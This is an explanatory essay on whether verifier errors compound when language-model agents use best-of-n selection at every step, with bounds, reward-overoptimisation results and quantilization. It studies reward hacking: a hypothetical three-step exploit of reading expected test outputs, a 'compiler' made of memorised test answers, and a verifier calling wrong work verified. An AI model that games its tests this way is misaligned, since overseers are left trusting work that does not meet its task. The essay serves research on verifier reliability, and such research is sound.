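# Do verifier errors compound when an AI agent searches at every step?

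## What does it mean to search against a verifier at every step?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task one action at a time. The model writes an action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web query. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries it out and returns the output, which the model uses to decide on its next action. A run, from the task to the final submission, can take dozens of these steps. Because the model samples each action from the many it might have written, it can finish a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Search at run time uses that variation without retraining anything. A model called the generator proposes several options, and a verifier, which is whatever scores or chooses among them, picks one.

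Most verifiers make mistakes. A mistake spoils only one choice if the agent consults the verifier once, on finished work. But when an agent consults it at each of fifty steps, every choice affects the next, so mistakes can interact. Over a long run, they might cancel out or grow. Because each chosen result is carried forward, the whole run might also drift towards whatever the verifier overrates.

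### One step of the loop

Best-of-n means drawing n candidates and keeping the one the verifier ranks highest. Step-level selection does this at every step. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for agents that work in a computer terminal. At step t, the agent's history hₜ contains the task description and every action so far with its output. The generator draws n candidate actions from this history. The verifier reads the history and the candidates and returns one candidate, a*. The harness executes a*, the environment returns an observation oₜ, and the new history is hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, a*, oₜ). The other n − 1 candidates are never executed and are not included in the new history, from which the generator draws the next n candidates.

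*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this loop in a small coding task. The agent has to merge user data from three files in different formats and write a report of conflicts, labelling each value source_a, source_b or source_c. At each turn, Qwen3.6, a mid-sized open model, generated eight candidates, and the stronger Kimi-K3 acted as the verifier and chose one. By the fourth turn, the agent had read the files, and all eight candidates wrote a merging script. Six used the right labels, but only one of those six also ran its script. Of the other two, one was broken, and one ran its script immediately but labelled the values a, b and c. Kimi-K3 chose the candidate with these wrong labels. Its stated reasons were that running the script allowed immediate checking and that the other candidate that ran its script would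 crash.

The chosen script crashed as well. The error message was added to the history, and the agent fixed the crash at turn 5. At turn 6 it checked the report against its own labels, and everything passed. At turn 7 Kimi-K3 picked the one candidate that submitted the work, and the task's tests then failed because they looked for source_a. Without selection, Qwen3.6 had passed this task in all four runs. Bhandari and colleagues present the case as a failure, but their method raised success rates across the benchmark.

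In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski distinguishes selection from control. Selection tries out many options, and only the final output counts. Control follows a single path, on which every decision changes the later ones. Step-level selection puts a selection process inside a controller. The verifier compares eight options before any is carried out, and the agent then carries out one, which changes the steps that follow.

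### Choosing steps, runs or versions

An alternative to searching at every step is to have the agent complete the task several times and choose one result at the end. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) defines both designs with the same verifier and three candidates. In the step-level version, the agent samples three actions at every decision and commits one to its history. In the run-level version, the agent works through the task three times independently, and the verifier picks one result to submit. Depending on the task, the verifier bases its choice on the final answers, the final code changes or the complete runs.

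Run-level selection doesn't change the steps within a run. That would probably have helped in the merging task, because if all four unaided runs succeed, even picking one at random gives correct work. But it also means the verifier can't correct a run that is going wrong at turn 4. Run-level selection also needs a separate copy of the environment for each attempt, and Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on somebody's own computer doesn't have these copies.

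An outer search loop sits further out still. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, wrap a coding agent in a program that scores each codebase the agent produces, then has the agent build on an existing one. The codebases form a tree with the starter code at its root. Zhao and colleagues compare three strategies for growing it:

- AIDE goes back to the highest-scoring version so far and drafts, debugs or improves from there.
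- Linear always works on the latest version and returns the last one.
- Autoresearch also follows a single chain, but holds on to the best-scoring version it has met.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) describes a wider family of methods, in which a search procedure keeps an archive of programs and selects which ones to use to produce the next generation. As in step-level selection, the score repeatedly influences what is generated next, but the procedure chooses among whole programs.

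The designs differ most in what they can undo. Step-level selection can stop a bad action before it runs, but once it has run, the agent can only repair the damage with further actions. Kang and colleagues give the example of installing the wrong package, which changes the environment for every later command. Run-level selection can discard a whole run, including its mistakes. An outer loop can return to an earlier version if its strategy allows it (AIDE does, Linear does not). However, any version built on a flawed one inherits the flaw until the agent removes it. None of these designs can unsend a message. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent restored from a checkpoint may even repeat actions that had already taken effect, such as payments.

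Tree search seems to offer the best of these designs. It tries several continuations from the same intermediate state, sees how they turn out, and returns to the most promising. This requires saving a state and restoring it later. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is difficult for coding agents, which usually work in isolated software environments called Docker containers. Tools for saving a running container may not preserve shared memory or the links between processes. Replaying all earlier commands in a fresh container is slow and may not lead to the same state, since timing and outside systems vary. The paper therefore uses only step-level and run-level selection.

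Restoring an agent's earlier state has since become easier. *DeltaBox* (Dong, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves and restores both files and running processes in milliseconds. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the file system after every turn and can branch from any eligible turn, provided the agent leaves no background processes running. This was never much of a problem for written reasoning, where deleting the last line of text restores the previous state. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) classes actions in plain reasoning as reversible, those in web navigation as perhaps reversible, and those in goal-oriented conversation as irreversible. Much of the research on verifier errors concerns reasoning, so its results may not apply to agents whose actions are harder to undo.

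### What can serve as a verifier

Step-level selection needs a process verifier, which judges unfinished work. An outcome verifier judges finished work, and at turn 4 there is none yet. What a process verifier should measure is not obvious. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) uses two trained kinds. One estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and the other predicts whether each step is correct. The two can disagree, because a correct step may not help solve the problem, and a clumsy one may still leave it easy to finish.

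Researchers can train a verifier, as Zainullina and colleagues did on 80,000 runs, each labelled as a success or a failure. They can also prompt an ordinary language model, as Bhandari and colleagues did with Kimi-K3. They told it to choose the candidate most likely to make correct, genuine progress, and showed it the proposed commands but not the generator's reasoning. Kang and colleagues compare three ways of prompting such a judge. It can see all the candidates at once and choose one (listwise), score each separately (pointwise), or compare them two at a time (pairwise). With eight candidates, listwise judging takes one call, pointwise takes eight, and pairwise takes 28 if every pair is compared.

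Prompted judges can rate entire runs too. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, examine two runs on a task that asks for a faster but equivalent database query. Both produced a faster query. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish on the real database and compared the outputs. The other built a new database and never checked equivalence on the real one. The judging model's assessment mentioned this gap, but in hedged terms. Kwok and colleagues use the example as part of their case for fine-grained scores, because a coarse scale often gives two such runs the same mark.

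A test suite is a different kind of verifier. It runs the code, so a confident tone doesn't affect the result, but it checks only the behaviour somebody thought to test.

When a verifier passes work that is wrong, the result is a false positive. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, study the simplest setting, in which a program keeps drawing solutions until one passes. Suppose a generator is right with probability c, every right answer passes, and a wrong answer passes with probability f. The chance that a passing answer is right is then

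c / (c + (1 − c)f).

With c = 0.3 and f = 0.1, about 81% of the candidates that pass are correct. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one passes, but doesn't raise this percentage. With a weaker generator (c = 0.15) and the same verifier, it falls to about 64%.

Stroebl and colleagues consider the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer, much less serious because the program can draw another answer. This reasoning mostly doesn't apply to step-level selection. The verifier in Kang and colleagues' loop ranks candidates and must return one, even if all eight are poor. The agent also doesn't draw again from the same history after a bad choice, because the run has already continued from that choice.

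### Discarding good work and accepting bad work

Verifier mistakes can ruin a run in two ways, and a falling success rate does not show which has happened.

The verifier may discard good partial solutions. Yu and colleagues study this in step-level beam search, which is similar to step-level selection but keeps several partial solutions at each step. The search starts each step with K partial solutions, keeps the b that the verifier ranks highest, and extends each of those into K/b new candidates. If none of the b it keeps is viable, the search will fail however well it handles the remaining steps. This can happen just because the verifier is poor at telling candidates apart, even if none of them is misleading.

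The verifier may also accept work that looks good but does not give the user the result they wanted. This is called proxy exploitation, or often reward hacking, because the score is a proxy for what the user wants. Zhao and colleagues found a blatant case in which a 2,900-line "compiler" was really a lookup table of memorised test inputs. Exploitation in this sense does not require intent, since it also occurs when a generator produces flawed work at random and the verifier favours one kind of flaw.

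A single choice often contains both mistakes, since picking a flawed candidate usually means dropping a sound one. At turn 4 of the merging task, Kimi-K3 passed over six scripts with the right labels, and by turn 7 it described the work as complete and verified. The second judgement makes the run a mild case of proxy exploitation, though nothing suggests that Qwen3.6 was aiming for that. Telling the two failures apart over many runs requires both the verifier's score and an independent check, such as held-out tests that neither the agent nor the search can access. A verifier score that rises while the independent result stays flat or falls suggests exploitation. If the verifier has only discarded good options, its score need not rise.

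### How errors might combine

Suppose the verifier is equally fallible at every step, and the run gets longer. Four things could happen.

Verifier errors could partly cancel, add up, or multiply. If the verifier overrates some actions and underrates others, independently and with no consistent lean, the errors partly cancel. 100 errors of equal size then typically total about ten times a single error, because the total grows with the square root of their number. If the errors all lean the same way, they add up to 100 times a single error. If they multiply, and each step inflates the odds of a bad kind of run by 5%, then 100 steps inflate those odds about 130-fold. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls this growth "error amplification" and traces the expectation of it to the "curse of horizon", a piece of machine learning folklore which holds that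 long sequences tend to magnify the errors of learned models.

Zainullina and colleagues give a familiar calculation: an agent that gets 80% of its decisions right might have a 0.8^T chance of completing T steps without a mistake, or about 11% for ten steps. They add that this depends on how well the agent can correct itself. The formula gives the chance of success only if every mistake is fatal, and many mistakes in agent work are not.

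The fourth possibility is that the environment's feedback corrects the errors. In another of Bhandari and colleagues' cases, the agent had to write a C program that did exactly what a compiled program did, a task at which all four unaided runs had failed. At turn 47 the verifier picked a candidate that drafted the program, while most of the others went on analysing. The agent then spent turns 48 to 79 comparing the draft's output with the original's and fixing the differences, until the outputs were identical.

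The merging task shows the limits of such correction. The crash produced an error message, and the agent repaired it one turn later. The wrong labels produced no error message because the agent's own check used them too. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which early mistakes stay in an agent's working material and later steps reuse them as if they were correct. Even visible evidence of an error may not help. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and in 72% of them something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often feedback saves a run, but it suggests that an error message helps little if the agent ignores it.

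## How much selection pressure do many small choices add up to?

Choosing the highest-scoring of eight candidate actions changes an agent's behaviour only slightly, but doing so at every step of a long run can change the run greatly. Selection pressure is how far choosing by score moves the agent's behaviour from what its generator would do unaided. Its upper limit can be calculated with simple arithmetic and is the same for good and bad verifiers.

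### One choice

If the generator produces an action y with probability p(y), and best-of-n selects it with probability q(y), then q(y)/p(y) is at most n. This is because the verifier can choose y only if y is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n × p(y). Best-of-8 can therefore make an action at most eight times as likely as it was.

That limit concerns the single most favoured action. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change across all of them:

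KL(q‖p) = the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the actions y that selection produces.

The divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero if selection changes nothing. At one nat, the chosen actions are typically about 2.7 times as likely with selection as without it.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Let u be an action's position when all possible actions are ranked by the verifier's score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its density is 1. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is nuⁿ⁻¹. This is also the likelihood ratio between the best of n and a single draw, and it peaks at n at the top of the ranking. Averaging its logarithm over the chosen actions gives log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.20 nats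 for n = 8.

Researchers long used this formula as the exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any number of draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n draws almost never repeat. This condition suits long texts better than agent steps, where the next move is often obvious. If the generator proposes the same command eight times, the verifier has nothing to choose between, and the step adds no selection pressure.

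Both limits assume that the generator samples each candidate independently from the same history. They don't cover asking it for eight deliberately different actions in one reply.

### Many choices

The likelihood ratios multiply over a run. A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its actions and the environment's responses. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whether or not a verifier chose it, so the response probabilities cancel when we compare a run's probability with and without selection. This leaves one ratio per step, each at most n, so selection can make a run of T steps at most nᵀ times as likely.

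Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the KL divergence over T choices is at most T times the limit for one choice. Beirami and colleagues prove this for text that a model writes in blocks, using best-of-n to choose each block. If runs differ in length, T is the average number of choices.

Take n = 8 and T = 34. The limit is 34 × 1.20, or about 41 nats. Run-level selection would have the same limit if the verifier chose once among about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ complete runs. The step-level agent generates only 272 candidate actions. (The two are equivalent only in KL. The cap on how much likelier any one run can become is 8³⁴, or about 5 × 10³⁰, for the step-level agent, and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ for the run-level one.)

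A limit of 41 nats permits almost anything. If a program keeps generating runs until one has some chosen property, and unaided runs have that property with probability w, the program's KL divergence from the generator is log(1/w). A divergence of 41 nats is therefore enough to guarantee a kind of run that the generator produces once in 6 × 10¹⁷ attempts. Any failure worth worrying about is more common than that, so the limit can't rule it out.

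The real pressure may be much lower, though. A verifier that chose at random would add none. Some of the measured divergence is also harmless, because scripts that differ only in their variable names count as different outputs. A verifier that consistently favored certain names could add many nats of divergence without affecting whether the code works.

### A three-step exploit

Suppose an agent could pass its tests dishonestly in three steps: find the file with the expected outputs, read it, and write a program that returns them. If the agent takes each step with probability 0.01 once it has taken the earlier ones, then without search it completes the exploit with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

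Run-level best-of-8 raises the probability of completing the exploit from one in a million to at most eight in a million, even if the verifier always ranks a cheating run first. With step-level best-of-8, at least one of the eight candidates contains the next step of the exploit with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 0.077. If the verifier always ranks such a step first, the agent completes the exploit with probability 0.077³, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. That is about 460 times the unaided probability and 58 times the run-level one, although both best-of-8 designs generate 24 actions.

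This result depends on the verifier scoring the early steps above the alternatives, before the exploit has succeeded. If it gives a higher score only to the program that passes the tests, and not to finding or reading the file, the first two steps keep their probabilities of 0.01 each. The probability of the whole exploit is then 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, slightly below the run-level figure. Step-level selection amplifies a multi-step exploit much more than run-level selection only if the verifier rewards partial progress towards it.

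Longer runs give the exploit more chances. Suppose that at any of 34 steps, the generator proposes the next missing part of the exploit with probability 0.01, that nothing undoes a completed part, and that the verifier always prefers the exploit. The probability that the agent completes it is then:

| Parts in the exploit | Unaided | Run-level best-of-8 | Step-level best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 29% | 94% | 94% |
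| Two | 4.5% | 31% | 75% |
| Three | 0.5% | 3.7% | 49% |

If an exploit takes only one bad step, it is equally likely to appear whether the agent searches over steps or runs, because in both cases it is absent only if all 272 candidate actions lack it. The designs differ when the exploit needs several parts. Run-level selection can find it only if one unaided run contains them all, whereas step-level selection can keep each part as it appears and build on it. Step-level selection helps in the same way with honest work that needs several unlikely steps, which is why people use it.

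The amount of selection pressure determines how much behaviour can change, and the verifier determines the direction of that change. If the verifier instead always rejects a step of the exploit when it has an alternative, that step gets through only when all eight candidates contain it, which has probability 0.01⁸, or 10⁻¹⁶. One such rejection is enough to stop the exploit. In the original three-step example, a verifier that favoured the first two steps and rejected the third would let the exploit through with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁹.

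Rejection works this well only against rare mistakes. If the generator makes a particular mistake in 90% of its candidates, all eight candidates contain it 43% of the time, and even a perfect verifier then has to pick one with the mistake. When the verifier instead favours an action, the effect is most dramatic if the generator would rarely take that action.

Drawing many candidates can also expose rare failures in a single choice. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that removes outputs a safety model considers unsafe, then returns the remaining one with the highest reward score. Suppose 1% of all draws are unsafe outputs that pass the filter and outscore every safe one. The system then returns an unsafe output at least 63% of the time with 100 draws, and at least 99% of the time with 500. The paper also constructs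 cases where the unsafe share, and with it the average error of both the safety and reward models, is arbitrarily small. An unsafe result is still 95% likely if the number of draws is about three divided by that share. A verifier's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its reliability under heavy selection, because the few outputs it ranks highest barely affect the average. These results assume independent, complete outputs or runs, and the paper excludes tree search and other stepwise procedures.

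### When more selection makes the result worse

In the exploit example, the verifier either favored or penalized the exploit. Most verifiers score ordinary candidates correctly but overrate some of their top-scoring candidates. With such a verifier, more selection should improve results at first and then make them worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure this pattern carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their verifiers were reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the true result would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the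 larger model, and used these as verifiers for best-of-n. The generator was a GPT-3-style model with 1.2 billion parameters.

The verifier's own score kept rising with n. The gold reward rose, levelled off and, under enough selection, fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold reward over the unaided generator, and α and β are constants that depend on the verifier. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β. Since d is a square root, the verifier has undone all of its own good work at four times the KL divergence of the peak. They chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted a run up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

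Larger verifiers, and verifiers with more training data, gave better results. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, so the more capable generator did not exploit the verifier sooner in these experiments. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two generator sizes and thought neither model could deliberately manipulate a verifier. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

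They attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Random noise in the verifier's scores makes selection less effective, which lowers α, but under ordinary assumptions about the noise it never makes the curve turn down. They think the fall comes mostly from outputs unlike anything in the verifier's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from typical answers that longer is better, and keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing.

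*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later reported more extensive measurements, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and verifiers with 0.6 to 4 billion. It derives its law from a theoretical model instead of choosing a curve that fits. The law accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments and holds for both best-of-n and a method that reweights outputs by their reward.

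Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ask when a rise and fall must happen. Their theorem covers any selection method with a single setting, such as n in best-of-n, and has three conditions:

- Turning the setting up must shift probability consistently towards outputs that the verifier ranks higher. For any two settings, the ratio of the new probability to the old must increase all the way up the ranking.
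- The rate at which an output's log-probability changes with the setting must also vary continuously and increase with rank.
- The true reward must be bounded and non-negative.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions, since its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. Under the theorem, average true reward changes direction at most once as the setting increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

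The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the verifier's ranking and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. This meets every condition of the theorem, but the average true reward is 0.49 at n = 1, 0.90 at n = 10, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so it rises, falls and then rises again. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if true reward rises along the verifier's ranking up to some point and falls beyond it. That is plausible for a verifier that only the best-looking outputs fool, but it is an extra assumption. Without it, a team that saw its results start to fall couldn't be certain that they would keep falling.

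Khalaf and colleagues also built a verifier of this kind. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and had the verifier give each its true score, except among the top-scoring answers, where better answers got lower scores. True reward rose with n and then fell. When they reversed only the top 5%, plain best-of-n was already clearly worse at about n = 50 than a version they had tuned against the true scores. This is unsurprising because the best of 50 draws comes from the top 5% of the ranking 92% of the time. Results varied for reward models trained in the ordinary way. Some showed the same rise and fall. When a verifier disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best policy was not to select at all.

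### Why these curves don't predict long runs

Gao and colleagues' experiments don't support applying their formula to the 41 nats of a 34-step run with best-of-8. If a verifier's curve peaked at 10 nats, the formula would put the gain back at zero at 40, and the run would do slightly worse than an unaided one. But their data end at about 10 nats, and they found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods of optimisation. For instance, reinforcement learning against the same verifiers used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its curve had a different shape. They point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly while using little KL, whereas changes with no bearing on the reward can use a lot. They list beam search, a close relative of step-level selection, among the methods they had not tried.

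The two designs also put pressure on different parts of the verifier's ranking. A verifier that chose among 10¹⁸ runs would select one from the extreme top of its ranking, where outputs probably resemble nothing in its training data. Choosing among eight actions at a time never reaches that extreme. About a third of the chosen actions come from the top 5% of the ranking, or about 11 over 34 steps, and each is only moderately unusual. The run as a whole can still become very unusual, but only if these choices shift it in the same direction.

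Khalaf and colleagues' result has a similar gap. It describes independent draws from a single ranking as n grows, whereas in a long run n stays at eight and the number of steps grows. The candidates at step 20 depend on the first 19 choices and on the environment's replies, which can bring in evidence that no verifier had at the start. Step-level selection therefore doesn't pick the best run from a fixed ranking, and we can't use the theorem to predict whether the true result changes direction once, several times or never.

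Bhandari and colleagues got higher success rates by selecting at every turn, which gives some reason to doubt the pessimistic extrapolation. But a curve for Kimi-K3 as a verifier might look quite different from one for a small reward model from 2022.

### Choosing at random from the top

If the danger lies at the top of the verifier's ranking, an agent could avoid always taking the top candidate. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised this idea as quantilization. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from these in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a pure maximiser. For a language-model agent, the natural base distribution is the generator's output distribution.

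The guarantee follows from a lemma in Carey (2019), *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, which states that a quantilizer chooses no action with more than 1/q times its original probability. Suppose each action has a hidden cost, zero or more, that the proxy score leaves out. Because expected cost is the sum of each action's cost times its probability, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is. In the examples from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, choosing from the top 10% multiplies expected cost by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% multiplies it by at most 100. Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit cost in this way.

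Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because it makes no action more than n times more likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 moves log 8, or 2.08 nats, from the generator, which is further than the 1.20 nats best-of-8 moves. The quantilizer's advantage is that its limit doesn't loosen as the agent examines more candidates, as best-of-n's does.

The guarantee weakens quickly over several steps. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of T steps, it can make a run up to (1/q)ᵀ times more likely, so its expected harm can be up to (1/q)ᵀ times that of the unaided generator. The three-step exploit reaches this limit when q = 0.1 and the verifier ranks each exploit step at the top. Each step's probability then rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and the whole exploit becomes a thousand times more likely. Over 34 steps, the limit is 10³⁴, which is too high to offer any protection.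 To keep the limit for the whole run at 10, the agent would have to set q at about 0.93 for each step. It would then discard only the worst 7% of its options at each step and give up most of the benefit of having a verifier.

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey avoids the problem by treating a multi-step task as a single choice among policies, which are rules for acting throughout the task. The limit is then 1/q for the whole task but, as with run-level selection, the verifier can't correct a run halfway through.

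Carey's experiments suggest that the guarantee is only a rough guide to performance. He used three games with deliberately flawed proxy scores, and trained quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forwards earned its proxy score by leaning forwards. The quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the proxy in all three games. They did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two games, including the only one for which theory gave a guarantee. Carey also proves that quantilization has no guarantee if the proxy can underrate actions without limit, so the guarantee needs a proxy that errs mainly by overrating them.

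How much harm repeated selection can do depends on how the harm arises. The factor (1/q)ᵀ applies when harm needs a chain of choices that all go wrong. If each step instead does its own separate harm, with the same expected value under the generator whatever happened earlier, quantilizing multiplies the expected harm of each step, and therefore the total, by at most 1/q, however long the run. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions under a similar independence assumption, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. The assumption is doubtful for an agent in a terminal. A wasted web query does about the same harm whenever it happens, but a wrong label in a script can be harmless or ruinous depending on what the agent later builds on it.

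## When do small verifier errors multiply, and when do they cancel?

The usual argument that errors compound is the 0.8^T calculation from earlier. Even if an agent gets 95% of its steps right, its chance of completing T steps without a mistake is 0.95^T if mistakes are independent, which is 60% for 10 steps, 7.7% for 50 and 0.6% for 100. These are also its success rates if mistakes are never repaired and any one of them makes the run fail.

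The result changes a lot without these assumptions. If only one mistake in ten is fatal, the agent succeeds in 78% of 50-step runs. If every mistake damages the work but the agent has a 50% chance of repairing the damage at each later step, the chance that the work is sound falls to about 91% and then stays there. Mistakes may also cluster. Suppose the agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs at 10% of steps on the other half. It still errs at 5% of steps overall, but it completes about half of its 50-step runs without a mistake.

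The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without the verifier. Suppose the generator alone is right at 90% of steps and selection raises this to 95%. Over 50 steps, the chance of a run without mistakes rises from 0.5% to 7.7%, about fifteen times as high. A low value of 0.95^T means that long tasks are hard and is not evidence that the verifier does harm.

### A small bias repeated at every step

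Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a more precise model. A generator writes a sequence of H actions, and each finished sequence has a weight, with better sequences weighted higher. The ideal process verifier gives every unfinished sequence its true value, the average weight it would have if the generator finished it unaided. The agent draws each action with a probability proportional to the generator's probability for that action times the verifier's value for the resulting sequence. With the ideal verifier, this proportional sampling produces each finished sequence with a probability proportional to its probability under the generator times its weight. If correct sequences have weight 1 and wrong ones 0, the agent writes only correct sequences, in the same proportions as the generator would.

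Rohatgi and colleagues then let the verifier be wrong by a factor of at most 1 + ε in either direction. In their first example, the generator writes a string of H letters, each *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*. If an unfinished string has no *c* so far and m letters to go, its true value is (2/3)^m. The flawed verifier multiplies this value by 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is an *a*, and otherwise gives it correctly. The agent still never writes a *c*, but it writes *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2.

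With ε = 0.1, that probability is 52.4%, so a string of 400 letters contains about 210 *a*s instead of 200. The number of *a*s in a correct string has a standard deviation of 10, so this drift is about one standard deviation. The drift grows in proportion to H, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √H. Measured in standard deviations, the drift is of order ε√H, and at 10,000 letters it is almost five. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is also at least of order ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1.

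The same bias looks much larger in the probabilities of single strings, because it multiplies at each step. A string of 400 *a*s is about 120 million times as likely as it should be, though still far too rare ever to appear. Moderately rare events are more worrying. The chance of more than 240 *a*s rises from roughly 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 1,000. If a failure occurred only in such strings, a 10% error at each step would make it about 40 times as common, while a typical string would look almost normal.

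None of this makes any string incorrect. The verifier scores one harmless letter above another, and the drift matters only if someone wants the right variety of strings or cares about something else that comes with the letter *a*. Rohatgi and colleagues also tested trained verifiers. In the letter task, proportional sampling ended further from the target than sampling with backtracking, and the gap widened with H. They then had a small language model write test cases for a Python function and looked only at valid ones. The lengths of the test cases again strayed further from the target without backtracking, but only by about two standard errors, and the types of object in them showed no clear difference.

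Whether a bias cancels depends on what one measures. If the verifier overrates *a* on half of the steps and *b* on the other half, the expected number of *a*s returns to 200. But the distribution over whole strings is as far from the target as before, with a KL divergence of about 0.45 nats, because the agent still favours a particular letter at each position.

### Why a consistent verifier doesn't amplify

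Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the drift does not grow with length if the verifier is consistent. They call a verifier consistent if its value for an unfinished sequence equals the average of its values after the next action, weighted by the generator's probabilities. With a consistent verifier, proportional sampling ends within a total variation distance of √(2 log(1 + ε)) of the target, apart from a small sampling error. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.44 at any length. Their general bound, for verifiers that may be inconsistent, is H times as large.

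The flawed verifier in the letter example is inconsistent. Just after an *a*, it overrates the string by 10%, but it overrates the correct continuations by only 5% on average, because only one of the two good letters gets the bonus. The bonus for each *a* is gone from the score by the next step, when a new *a* gets another. The agent's preference for *a* builds up over hundreds of steps, even though no score is ever wrong by more than 10%.

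A consistent verifier would have to keep each bonus in its score. A string with 200 *a*s would then score about 190 million times too high, which breaks the 10% limit. The limit on a consistent verifier's error at any one moment therefore also limits how strongly it can favour anything over the whole run.

One way to build a consistent verifier is to compute its value from the ratio of the probabilities that two language models assign to the same text. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains earlier reports that such verifiers guide generation better than ones trained to predict a value directly. Training on outcomes does not guarantee consistency, and there is no obvious reason to expect it from a prompted judge that compares eight commands afresh at every turn.

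In their second example, the verifier isn't biased towards any action. The generator writes zeros and ones with equal probability, but the target favours ones, so the agent should write a one 73% of the time. The verifier gives each sequence the true value of that sequence without its last digit, so its scores are correct but one step late. Both candidates for the next digit therefore get the same score, and the agent writes ones 50% of the time, as it would without a verifier.

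In this example the loss is 23 ones per hundred digits at any length, so the total loss grows in proportion to length. Something similar can happen to an agent in a terminal. Often only a command's output shows that the command was a mistake, and by then the mistake has hurt the chances of all eight next candidates equally. The verifier can detect that the run is going badly, but this doesn't help it choose between the candidates unless the agent can go back.

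The limit of 1 + ε in these results applies to every unfinished sequence, which is a much stronger condition than a small average error. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a verifier for 40-digit sequences whose average error on the generator's own sequences is about one in a million. The target gives more than half of its probability to a single sequence, but in the worst case, no method that relies on this generator and verifier produces that sequence with a probability above one in a million. The verifier's errors are all on sequences that begin with twenty zeros. The generator hardly ever produces these, so the average error is small, but good selection leads the search to them.

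### When only the ranking counts

Best-of-n amplifies small verifier errors more than proportional sampling does, because it picks the highest-scoring candidate however small its lead. In the letter example, a 10% error raised the probability of an *a* from 50% to 52% under proportional sampling. With the same verifier, best-of-8 picks an *a* whenever at least one of the eight candidates is an *a*, which happens 96% of the time, so a 400-letter string has about 384 *a*s. The number would be the same if ε were one in a million, since any bonus puts *a* ahead of *b*.

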